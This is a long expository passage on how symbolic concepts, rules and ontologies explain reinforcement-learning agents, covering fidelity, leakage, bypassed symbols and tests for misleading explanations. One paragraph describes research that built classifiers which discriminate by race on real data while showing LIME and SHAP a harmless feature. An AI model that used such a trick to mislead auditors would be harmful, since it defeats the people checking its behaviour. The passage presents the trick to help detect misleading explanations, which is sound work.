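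A concept bottleneck extends this idea by giving the policy only named concepts as input, so every decision depends on them. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built such agents for Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In Pong, they found that an agent relied on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of following the ball. The opponent tracks the ball closely, so its paddle is a good indicator of the ball's height. The agent's high score therefore didn't reveal the problem, but the agent played badly when the opponent was hidden.

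The names helped the researchers find this fault and correct it, by removing the opponent's paddle from the list of concepts and retraining the agent so that it had to use the ball. A junction controller could have a similar fault if it had learned to respond to the queue behind a stopped ambulance instead of the ambulance itself. It would do well in busy traffic and fail on an empty road at night. An engineer could detect this from the concepts the controller uses, unless their values carry information that their names leave out, a problem called leakage.

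### Symbols in the goal or reward

If the controller has a reward machine, the engineer gets a different answer: "An ambulance was present, so the machine was in its Emergency state and the ambulance's waiting time counted tenfold." The engineer learns why Switch was the right choice by the designers' standard. But a badly trained network could choose Switch by accident while the machine was in the same state, so the explanation doesn't show that the network chose it for that reason.

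Reward decomposition gets closer to the decision. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each named part of the reward and adds them up:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k(s,a)$$

Suppose the estimates match the rewards in the earlier reward-machine example:

| Part of the reward | Keep | Switch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ambulance's waiting time | −50 | +100 |
| Other vehicles' waiting times | 0 | −40 |
| Total | −50 | +60 |

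The agent takes the action with the higher total, so these numbers determine its choice. Without the ambulance's row, it would have chosen Keep. The engineer still doesn't know how the network computed +100, and it could have used the length of the queue.

Symbols can also select the goal while a network chooses the actions. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents NEXUS, which has a separate network for each skill, such as surfacing for oxygen or shooting enemies in Seaquest. Readable rules determine which skill is in use, and a language model helps to write both the rules and the skills' rewards. A junction controller of this kind could report that it is clearing a path because an emergency vehicle is at a red light. The rules wouldn't show why it changed the lights at that moment instead of five seconds later, because the skill's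 network chose the timing.

The rules explain more of the agent's choices when only one can apply at a time. One version of NEXUS works this way, so a person can trace every choice of skill to a single rule. Another version lets several rules apply at once and uses learned Q-values to choose among their skills. In that version, if the submarine is short of oxygen and a shark is close, the rules explain why surfacing and shooting are both available, but not why the agent picked one of them.

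An explanation that names a skill also depends on the network having learned that skill. Emunds and colleagues tested this on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter, a survival game. In Seaquest, agents without skill-specific rewards mainly learned to shoot enemies, while the NEXUS agents learned the intended skills more evenly. In Kangaroo, the NEXUS agents reliably learned to move up and collect fruit, while the others concentrated on threats. These results, from six training runs per method, make "moving up" a credible description of what the skill's network does. The agents received the objects directly from the game, so the experiments don't test whether the description would still be accurate if the agent misidentified objects.

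### A description made after training

Researchers can also leave a trained network as it is and describe its behaviour. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) does this for two agents that manage mobile-phone networks. One divides radio capacity among three services: broadband, messages that need very short delays, and traffic from large numbers of connected devices. The other decides which of seven users a base station serves at the same time.

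SymbXRL turns numbers into logical terms. For example, "inc(users, Q4)" means that the number of users has increased and is in the top quarter of the values observed. It counts how often each symbolic action occurs and records how the action affects the network. It also builds a knowledge graph in which the nodes are actions and the links show which action tends to follow which.

Applied to the junction, this method might produce the statement "When an emergency vehicle's waiting time is increasing, the controller switches in 80 per cent of cases." The engineer learns of a pattern that they couldn't see in any single log entry. The statement doesn't explain the remaining 20 per cent or separate the effect of the ambulance from that of the queue behind it.

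Duttagupta and colleagues compared two versions of the capacity agent, one whose reward favours broadband and one whose reward favours short delays. The second was only slightly better at keeping the queue of delay-sensitive messages short. They concluded that changing the reward weights was not enough to produce the intended behaviour. This is useful to a designer, although a plot of the queue lengths would have shown it too.

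SymbXRL also emphasises that its description is compact, with 180 nodes for the capacity agent compared with 31,752 for EXPLORA, an earlier method that works with the original numbers. However, an EXPLORA node describes a joint decision about all three services, while SymbXRL's formula counts 60 descriptions for each service separately. Combining them would give up to $60^3 = 216{,}000$ joint descriptions. Much of the reduction therefore comes from leaving out which decisions occurred together, so a reader can see from a node that broadband gained capacity, but not which service lost it.

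People can also use SymbXRL's terms to give the agent instructions, which Duttagupta and colleagues call intents. In one test, the researchers told the agent not to serve user 6 for about 500 steps. The program searched for similar past situations in which the agent hadn't served that user, and reused the action that had earned the most reward. The total reward rose above the original agent's. It fell rapidly when the researchers instead deleted user 6 from each decision.

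Without such a constraint, reusing better actions from the past raised the median total reward by 11.76 per cent, compared with 0.07 per cent for Metis, a method based on decision trees. The symbolic records therefore contain information that can improve the agent. But the program searches them automatically, so the gain is not evidence that a person understands the agent. A table of past states, actions and rewards without names might produce a similar gain. Duttagupta and colleagues judged for themselves how clear the explanations were and did not ask network operators to use them.

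### Turning behaviour into rules

Inductive logic programming produces a description of an agent that can be used to predict its actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) starts with predicates written by people and a record of the agent's decisions. For each situation, the record contains the facts, the action the agent took and the actions it didn't take. A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the agent's choices.

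In one example, the agent drives a car across an intersection with other vehicles. According to the resulting rules, it regulates its speed mainly by its distance from crossing vehicles and accelerates only if none is in the way. For the traffic-light controller, the method might produce "Switch if an ambulance is at a red light." This rule is short and easy to test on further cases. But like the Pong agent's high score, a close match between the rule and the network's behavior could hide that the network responds to something else that usually occurs at the same time.

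How well such rules match the agent is called fidelity. The simplest measure is the share of situations in which the explanation predicts the agent's action:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat a(s_t)=a_t\}$$

Here $\hat a(s_t)$ is the predicted action, $a_t$ is the action the agent took, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Fidelity can be misleading if one action is much more common than the others. If the controller chooses Keep in 900 of 1,000 decisions, the rule "always Keep" has a fidelity of 90 per cent but predicts none of the switches for ambulances. An engineer who cares about ambulances should measure fidelity separately in situations that include one.

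Veronese and colleagues use an activation rate for each action $a$:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ and the rules derive } a}{\text{times the agent took } a}$$

This avoids the problem of the common action, but the activation rate doesn't penalise rules that derive an action too often. In the same 1,000 decisions, the rule "always Switch" would get an activation rate of 100 per cent for Switch, although it would be wrong 900 times. ILASP discourages such rules because its examples include the actions the agent didn't take, but a reader also needs to know how often the agent takes an action when the rules derive it.

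In their main test, Veronese and colleagues trained two agents to deliver shelves in a simulated warehouse, using ten random seeds, and extracted rules at different stages. The activation rate for the full set of rules rose from about 8 per cent to almost 30 per cent. They define this rate as a sum over actions, so it isn't simply the share of decisions that the rules explain. Even if it were an average, the rules would leave about 70 per cent of the agents' actions unexplained, so either way they are a poor basis for predicting the agents' behaviour as a whole.

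The figures for separate actions are more informative. The rate for loading a shelf rose sharply during training, while the rates for moving barely changed. Veronese and colleagues explain that an agent can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns, but has no substitute for loading. The loading rules also kept a fairly high activation rate in larger warehouses. A person could therefore trust the explanation of a loading decision more than that of a turn.

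To find out which facts matter to the agent, Veronese and colleagues count how many of the rules' conditions mention each feature. A condition in a rule that almost never applies counts as much as one in a rule that applies all the time, so the count reflects the text of the rules more than the agent. In a better test, they replace a value in the rules, such as "carrying a good shelf", with a random alternative and measure how far the activation rate falls. It fell most when they replaced values for what the agent carries and where the good shelves are, and least when they replaced values for the other agent's position.

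Two further measures compare sets of rules. The syntactic distance depends on the share of conditions that two sets have in common, and the semantic distance on whether they produce the same actions in the same situations. For example, the rules "Switch if the ambulance has waited at least 5 seconds" and "Switch if the ambulance has waited at least 6 seconds" would have the maximum syntactic distance but rarely lead to different actions. In a game where two agents defend a landmark against an opponent, the semantic distance between the defenders was nearly as large as the distance between a defender and the opponent. Veronese and colleagues suggest that the defenders had divided the work, each covering a different landmark. The defenders' shared score would not have revealed this division.

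### Symbols in the policy itself

If a rule determines the action, the engineer can use the symbols to explain fully why the agent chose it: "The ambulance was stationary at a red light, and a stationary car was on the road with the green light, so the ambulance rule derived Switch." This explanation doesn't show whether the vehicle really was an ambulance or whether the rule is a good one.

Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable imitation of an opaque one. DeRAN, presented by Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, takes the second approach. It learns formulas or rules that reproduce a neural network's outputs, then uses them to control the mobile-phone network. An operator who wants to explain a decision doesn't need to know how well they match the neural network, because the neural network no longer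 makes the decisions.

DeRAN works with concepts that experts choose, such as signal quality or the load on a cell, which is the area that one set of antennas covers. Small neural networks calculate a value between 0 and 1 for each concept from the relevant measurements. In one of the two tasks, the system decides when to hand a phone over from its current cell to a neighbouring one. The learned policy has only four branches:

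| Condition, checked in this order | Action |
|---|---|
| The neighbour's signal is better by more than 0.12, and its load is below 0.47 | Switch |
| The current signal is below 0.32, and the neighbour's is above 0.58 | Switch |
| Service degradation is above 0.50, the neighbour's signal is above 0.63, and its load is below 0.42 | Switch |
| None of these | Stay |

Suppose the current signal is 0.50, and the neighbouring cell has a signal of 0.65 and a load of 0.50. An operator can work out by hand that the phone stays because the neighbouring cell is too busy, and that it would switch if the load fell below 0.47.

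Reading the rules can also reveal possible faults. The second branch doesn't check the neighbour's load, so it can send a phone to a full cell. The third can move a phone from a signal of 0.90 to one of 0.65. That may be sensible when the current cell is overloaded, but the policy never checks the current cell's load, even though it is one of the five available concepts. An operator could ask an expert about these cases before deploying the policy.

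For dividing capacity between services, DeRAN learns formulas instead of rules. The score for the service that needs short delays is

$$z = 1.74c_1 + 1.26c_1^2 + 0.62c_1c_2 - 0.74c_3$$

where $c_1$ is the stress on the service, $c_2$ is the load and $c_3$ is the channel quality. With load and channel quality at 0.5, an increase in stress from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the score from 0.09 to 2.08. The formula shows that stress has a growing effect and that a poor channel earns the service more capacity. The actual share also depends on the scores of the other two services.

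### What the readable policy costs

Lu and colleagues tested both policies on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones, in five runs of 10,000 decisions each. DeRAN earned 78 per cent of the teacher's reward when dividing capacity and 87 per cent in the handover task. They measured the size of an explanation by its atoms, the smallest parts of a formula, rule, tree or graph. The table gives each method's average reward per step at its best setting:

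| Method | Capacity: reward | Capacity: atoms | Handover: reward | Handover: atoms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeRAN | 0.71 | 56 | 0.71 | 26 |
| SymbXRL | 0.65 | 206 | 0.55 | 152 |
| Metis | 0.43 | 532 | 0.38 | 103 |

DeRAN's performance depended heavily on its named concepts. When Lu and colleagues removed them and learned from the raw measurements, the share of the teacher's reward that DeRAN achieved fell from 78 to 58 per cent for capacity and from 87 to 54 per cent for handovers. Keeping the concepts but replacing the readable formulas with a neural network raised the capacity result by about nine percentage points, to 87 per cent. Replacing the readable rules for handovers in the same way made no real difference.

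The size comparison somewhat favours DeRAN because the count includes its formulas and rules but not the networks that calculate its concepts. Those networks also affect what the rules mean. Separate networks calculate the current cell's signal quality and the neighbour's, and training doesn't require them to use the same scale. A difference of 0.12 may therefore not mean that the neighbour's signal is stronger.

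Lu and colleagues audited the concepts by calculating how strongly each measurement affects them. Every concept depends on the measurements that experts had assigned to it, but this was inevitable because each network receives only those measurements. The directions of the effects are more useful evidence. For example, the value for service degradation increases when data speeds fall, as one would expect from its name. But Lu and colleagues describe one input of the stress concept as an error rate in the audit and as a delay in the list of measurements, so it is unclear what "stress" responds to.

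The rules also don't explain every action. Another network estimates the risk of each decision, and if the risk is too high, the system repeats a past decision that proved safe in a similar situation. Removing this safeguard raised the 99th-percentile delay in the handover task from 135 to 265 milliseconds. But when the safeguard intervenes, an operator who reads only the four branches will give the wrong reason for the system's action.

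### Can people predict the agent or find its faults?

Researchers can easily calculate fidelity and size without anyone reading the explanation. Veronese and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They argue that user studies give subjective results that differ between groups, and they want measures that are comparable across tasks. They leave user tests to future work. Objective measures can reveal a bad explanation, since nobody can reliably predict an agent from rules that don't match it, but a good score doesn't establish that people will interpret the rules correctly.

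For example, under one warehouse rule in their own paper, an agent loads if it is carrying nothing and a good shelf is at distance zero both to the east and to the south. The accompanying text describes this as an agent one cell directly below a good shelf. If the people who produced the rule can misdescribe it, a warehouse manager may well do the same.

Controlled user studies can measure such problems. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and then had to describe how it made decisions. Some saw bars showing how much of each named type of reward the agent expected, some saw maps of the parts of the screen that influenced it, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the control group.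 The named rewards alone did not produce a significant improvement, even though reward decomposition gives the actual numbers behind a choice.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reports better results with symbols. It uses a network of named causes and effects to explain the actions of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Among 120 participants, those who received the causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those who received either of two other types of explanation. This supports using named concepts if the explanation also connects them to the agent's goals. The result doesn't apply to an OntoDeM log, which lists the concepts without that connection.

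Someone who can predict what an agent will do may still miss its faults. For example, they may correctly predict that the Pong agent will return the ball without noticing that it watches the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues offer stronger evidence about finding faults. The concepts exposed a specific error, and when the researchers changed the agent's inputs, its behaviour changed as they had expected. But they were experts who had built the system, so their success doesn't show how often a traffic engineer would find a comparable error.

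### Symbols as a shared language

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm for Explainable and Advisable AI Systems* (Kambhampati et al., 2022) argues that people and machines need a shared symbolic language even if the machine doesn't reason with symbols internally. People already use symbols to explain their decisions and give advice. A symbolic interface could let a machine explain its decisions to people and take their advice, whereas few people could give useful advice by adjusting a network's weights.

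The experiments support the claim about advice fairly well. Duttagupta and colleagues excluded a user with one logical statement, and the agent complied without losing reward. In the earlier experiment with NUDGE, replacing "is bigger" with "same colour" adapted the agent to a new version of its game. Both results depend on a program that turns the statement into a change in behaviour. An instruction to an OntoDeM controller would have no effect if it only changed a label that the network never receives.

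There is less evidence that symbols give people an accurate understanding of an agent. One objection is that much of what a network has learned may have no short description in human terms, so a readable account must omit something. The low activation rates in the warehouse are consistent with this, although a better list of predicates might raise them. Supporters of a shared language can reply that explanations between people are incomplete too. A driver can usefully explain that she braked for a child without describing every movement of her foot. Omitted details matter only if they would change what the listener does next.

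Sharing a language also requires agreement about what its words cover. When the engineer tells the controller to let ambulances through, she probably means ambulances on an emergency call. If the ontology's class *Ambulance* also includes one returning to its depot, the controller will hold up traffic for it, and the log will correctly record an ambulance as the reason.

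## When do symbolic descriptions mislead?

One of OntoDeM's job-shop rules identifies broken machines when their status readings are unreliable. It compares the time of a machine's last breakdown, $b$, with the last time it started processing an order, $s$:

$$b > s \;\Rightarrow\; \text{status is Failure}$$

Suppose a machine starts an order at second 40 and breaks down at second 50, and a mechanic finishes repairing it at second 60.

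| Second | Event | $b$ | $s$ | True status | Rule derives |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 40 | Machine starts an order | – | 40 | Working | Nothing |
| 50 | Machine breaks down | 50 | 40 | Failed | Failure |
| 60 | Mechanic finishes the repair | 50 | 40 | Ready | Failure |
| 65 | Machine starts another order, if it gets one | 50 | 65 | Working | Nothing |

A broken machine can't start an order, so the rule derives Failure for every broken machine. But a repair changes neither $b$ nor $s$, so the rule still derives Failure once the machine is ready again. An accurate name for the condition would be "has broken down since it last started an order". If the scheduler sends no orders to machines labelled Failure, a repaired machine may never start the order that would clear its label.

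### Does the repaired machine stay idle?

Whether the rule misleads depends on when the program applies it. In the algorithm Ghanadbashi and colleagues published in 2023, a rule replaces a value only if the value is noisy. In their experiment, noise hides failures on four of the eight machines. If the program detects exactly which readings are wrong, it correctly applies the rule only while a machine is down. If it treats every status reading from those four machines as noisy, it replaces a correct "idle" with "Failure" after each repair. The paper doesn't explain how the program detects noise, and the printed steps of OntoDeM's later augmentation algorithm leave out the check for noise.

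The label can also clear without action by the scheduler, because a repaired machine can start another order that is already in its input buffer. In *Machine Shop*, a sample program for the simulation library SimPy, a broken machine continues production once it works again. If a factory's program did the same with an interrupted order and didn't record a new start, the machine would keep the label Failure while it was working.

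Finally, a learned policy may still choose a machine that looks broken. If it sends 1 per cent of orders there, the chance that none of the next 100 orders reaches the machine is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A fixed rule against using failed machines would stop these orders, so a machine that looks broken because its buffer is empty would stay idle for good.

The published results don't settle whether this happened. Idle repaired machines could explain why augmentation helped least with status readings, although Ghanadbashi and colleagues attribute this to status being less important for choosing a machine. Augmentation helped more under a light load than under a heavy one, even though one might expect the error to do more harm under a light load, because buffers should be empty more often. But losing a machine does more harm when there are many orders. Measuring how long machines keep the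 label after a repair would show directly whether the error occurred.

The fix is to record the time of the last repair, $r$, and derive Failure only if $b > r$. This condition becomes false at second 60, whether or not the machine gets another order.

### Inferred facts that look like measurements

A factory manager who reads "machine 3, hasStatus, Failure" can't tell whether a sensor reported the failure or the rule derived it, and could send a mechanic to a machine that works. The same ambiguity arose with the waiting times that OntoDeM infers from the traffic-light phase.

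Engineers can record the origin of each fact using PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for this purpose. The entry for machine 3 could then include the rule, the two times it compared and the original sensor reading, "idle". The sensor reading is especially useful because it alerts the manager to a disagreement.

Symbolic descriptions can also retain outdated conclusions, because SWRL rules can add facts but can't withdraw them. When the machine starts a new order at second 65, the condition for "Failure" no longer holds, but the fact derived earlier remains until the program deletes it or rebuilds its conclusions from current data. If a sensor adds "Working" in the meantime, the machine has two statuses. As with the two green approaches, an OWL reasoner may not report this as a contradiction.

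### When a concept's value carries something else

When a network learns to calculate the concepts, their values can also carry other information, which is called leakage. Suppose a junction controller has a concept called "ambulance waiting", with values from 0 to 1. During joint training with the policy, the value settles at 0.92 for an ambulance with a short queue behind it and 0.98 for one with a long queue. If the policy switches the lights only above 0.95, whether they switch for an ambulance depends on the queue. But an engineer would read both values as "yes" and conclude that the lights switched because of the ambulance.

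*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. A network learned two concepts, whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. Another model then used only the network's values for these concepts to predict whether digits other than 4 and 5 were odd or even. If the values had encoded only whether the digit was a 4 or a 5, both would have been "no" every time and the model could only have guessed. It did better than chance, so the values must have contained other information about the digits' shapes.

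*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general test, which compares how much information the learned values and the true concept labels each carry about the final answer. If the learned values carry more, that suggests leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage scores predicted well how a model responds when someone corrects its concepts. An operator who corrects "ambulance waiting", for example, may not get the expected effect if the policy was using that value to estimate the queue.

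Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.92 and 0.98. It also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as the difference between 0.6 and 0.99 when a camera image is blurred, so a drop in performance after rounding doesn't prove leakage. It is safer to train the concept detectors on labelled examples, freeze them before training the policy, and add a separate concept for the queue. OntoDeM's handwritten rules don't have this problem because training can't change what they calculate.

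### Decisions that bypass the symbols

Shindo and colleagues describe GRAIL's policies as highly interpretable because they consist of logic rules over learned concepts. This describes only one part of the agent, because GRAIL also keeps BlendRL's neural policy.

Suppose a junction controller of this kind gives the neural policy 90 per cent of the weight. The network gives Switch a probability of 0.9, and the rules give it 0.05. The combined probability is

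$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.815$$

The rules contribute only 0.005 of this, or about 0.6 per cent. An engineer who read the rules alone would expect Keep.

A single policy can also bypass the symbolic labels. An OntoDeM scheduler receives both the inferred label "Free" and the buffer counts from which a rule derives it. Its network may learn to use the counts and ignore the label, but the log would look the same if it used the label.

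Designers can prevent the policy from bypassing the named concepts by giving it only those concepts as input, as in a concept bottleneck. This may lower performance, since the rules alone scored far lower than BlendRL in Seaquest. If designers keep the neural policy, they should record how much each part contributed to each chosen action. Explanations based on the rules would then include a warning when the rules had hardly any influence.

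### Learned concepts that drift from their names

A concept's meaning can drift away from its name during training when the reward favours a different meaning. GRAIL reduces this risk by penalising departures from a language model's draft, but too strong a penalty prevents useful adaptation. This drift differs from what machine learning usually calls "concept drift", in which the data change over time.

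Even a successfully adapted term can mislead a reader. In Skiing, "left of flags" should refer to the midpoint between two flags, since the skier has to pass between them. A skier can therefore be to the right of the left-hand flag and still count as "left of flags". Someone who knows the term from Kangaroo will misunderstand a Skiing rule that uses it.

To detect drift, people can label a fixed set of situations from the game and compare the predicate's output with their labels at intervals during training. If agreement falls from 97 to 80 per cent, they should look at the cases that changed. If the new meaning is useful, it may be better to rename the predicate, for example to "far enough left to steer right", than to train it further.

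### Accurate on average, wrong about ambulances

As the rule "always Keep" showed, a description with high fidelity can still be wrong about ambulances. To test ambulances separately, engineers need about 59 correct predictions in a row before they can be 95 per cent confident that the description is wrong about fewer than 5 per cent of them, because a description with a 5 per cent error rate would have a $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$ chance of passing 59 independent tests. If an ambulance arrives once in 1,000 decisions and the controller decides every five seconds, collecting that many arrivals would take more than three days. Engineers could stage them in a simulator in an afternoon, but the result would then apply only to ambulances like the simulated ones.

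Errors can also stay hidden when a method builds its description from unrepresentative situations. LIME and SHAP, for example, explain a decision by altering the input and observing how the model responds. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) deliberately built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but used a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that these methods generate. The explanations then pointed to the harmless feature. A similar error can occur at a junction without any intent to deceive. If a description comes from records of ordinary traffic, there is no evidence behind its rule for ambulances on an empty road.

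### Things the ontology has no word for

Suppose a small delivery robot starts to cross the road. The traffic ontology divides participants into vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a neural classifier has one output for each. Softmax makes the three probabilities add up to 1, so the classifier might give "pedestrian" 0.6, "cyclist" 0.25 and "vehicle" 0.15. If the program takes the highest, it records the robot as a pedestrian.

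Labelling the robot as a pedestrian could be harmless if the controller only needs to know that the crossing is occupied, but it could cause trouble if the controller estimates how soon the crossing will be clear. A robot that loses its connection may stop in the middle of the road, and the log would then show a pedestrian standing there. If the program instead discarded objects that match no class well, the crossing would look empty.

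A class hierarchy allows a better response. The program could record the robot as a Participant of unknown type whenever every subclass has a probability below 0.8. A constraint against releasing cars while any participant is on the crossing would then protect the robot too. If engineers had written the constraint only for pedestrians, it would not apply to the robot.

The entry should also include the nearest match, its probability and the original sensor data, so a person can decide whether the ontology needs a new concept. Ghanadbashi and colleagues suggest techniques from research on ontology evolution for such updates.

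Low probabilities reveal only some of the gaps. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a network's highest probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for inputs it classifies correctly. The probabilities for the two groups overlap, so some unfamiliar objects still get a confident label.

Failed predictions are another sign that the ontology lacks a concept, especially when the missing concept is an event. Suppose a light has been green for 30 seconds, no car has moved, and the ontology contains no breakdown or blocked exit that would explain it. A police officer may be holding back the traffic. The controller can't infer this without a concept for it, but it can report "stationary on green, cause unknown" and prompt an operator to check.

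### Are readable rules enough?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton objects to the assumption that some types of model are automatically interpretable. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network. He distinguishes several senses in which a model can be transparent. In one, a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. In another, each part of the model, including every input, has a meaning that a person can understand.

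Large ontologies easily fail the first test. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs that might conflict, and a reader who checked one pair a minute would need more than eight working weeks. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of rule-based explanations and found that introducing new concepts slowed people down more than repeating the same terms did. An ontology that shortens its rules by defining more concepts may therefore be no easier to read.

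Showing only the rules that produced the current action makes the explanation shorter, but it can omit why the agent didn't act. If the ambulance rule doesn't apply because no ordinary car is stationary on the other road, the engineer needs to see that unmet condition. A useful display would therefore include rules that failed because only one condition was unmet.

The machine-status rule extends Lipton's objection to very small models. Anyone can do the calculation, but the word "Failure" misrepresents its result. Making a rule set short enough to read wouldn't fix a misleading label.

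Rudin argues for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She says that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal history, which predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts.

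Applied to an agent, Rudin's approach eliminates two of the failures above. If the rules choose every action, no neural policy can bypass them, and they describe the agent's choices as accurately in rare states as in common ones, though those choices may still be bad. The evidence on accuracy is also less favourable in control tasks than in her example, because DeRAN's readable policies earned less reward than their neural teachers.

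Rudin's approach does less to ensure that inputs mean what their names suggest. A rule that uses "ambulance waiting" is readable even if the network that computes that value also encodes the queue length in it. Rudin does discuss networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples, which would let people inspect the concept detectors too. But the machine-status rule is already fully readable, and a readable scheduler that always avoided machines labeled as failed would make the error worse, because it would never send them the occasional order that clears the label.

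Still, the status rule supports Rudin's position, because a person can find the mistake in it with a four-line timeline and correct it by changing one condition. If a neural network had learned the same mistake, engineers would first have to notice the idle machines and then work out why the scheduler avoided them.

### Trusting an explanation too much

People may not look for such mistakes if an explanation makes a system seem well understood. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, through experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model, and some could see how it calculated its predictions. Those who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict. But people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting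 the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found a related problem in that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Neither study used a reinforcement-learning agent, but a manager who reads "Failure" beside a machine faces a similar choice between accepting the label and checking it.

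One remedy is to make people form their own judgment first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports tests of designs that required this or interrupted quick agreement in other ways, such as making people wait for the advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing explanations, though participants liked them less. A traffic engineer investigating an incident could examine the camera footage before opening the controller's log. This would be impractical for decisions made every five seconds, most of which have to be checked automatically.

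### Tests that reveal a misleading description

Rerunning one decision without the ambulance tests the stated reason for that decision. To find out how often the reason is true, engineers could take 100 recorded situations in which the controller switched while an ambulance was waiting and rerun each without the ambulance. If the controller still switches in 92, the ambulance made the difference in only 8.

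Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) applied this kind of test to Atari agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Other researchers had explained such agents' behaviour using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network. When Atrey and colleagues changed the objects in the game, the agents' behaviour often did not support those explanations. They concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

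When engineers change a named concept, they also have to change the related facts. If they delete the ambulance but leave its waiting time in the total, the network receives input describing a situation that can't occur, and they may learn little from its response about how it normally behaves.

To test how much an agent depends on a concept over many decisions, engineers can shuffle the concept's values, such as those of "ambulance waiting", between situations and measure the change in performance. If performance doesn't change, the trained policy probably doesn't use the concept, or it can get the same information elsewhere. Shuffling all the concepts at once is a good test of whether the agent bypasses them, because an agent that still performs well must be relying on something else. Retraining the agent without a concept tests instead whether it could learn to do without it.

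Auditing the grounding means comparing the symbols with independent evidence, such as camera footage or maintenance records. A random sample can miss brief errors. If a machine has a false Failure label for 5 seconds in every 1,000, a random sample of 200 moments will contain about one such case. Checking machines just after repairs would expose the error almost immediately.

No single test is enough. The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle would pass an audit, because the paddle's position was correct. Only changing or hiding the paddle reveals the fault. In the machine-status rule, changing "Failure" to "Idle" may well make the scheduler send an order, which would confirm that the label affects its decisions, but checking the maintenance records is what reveals that the label is false.
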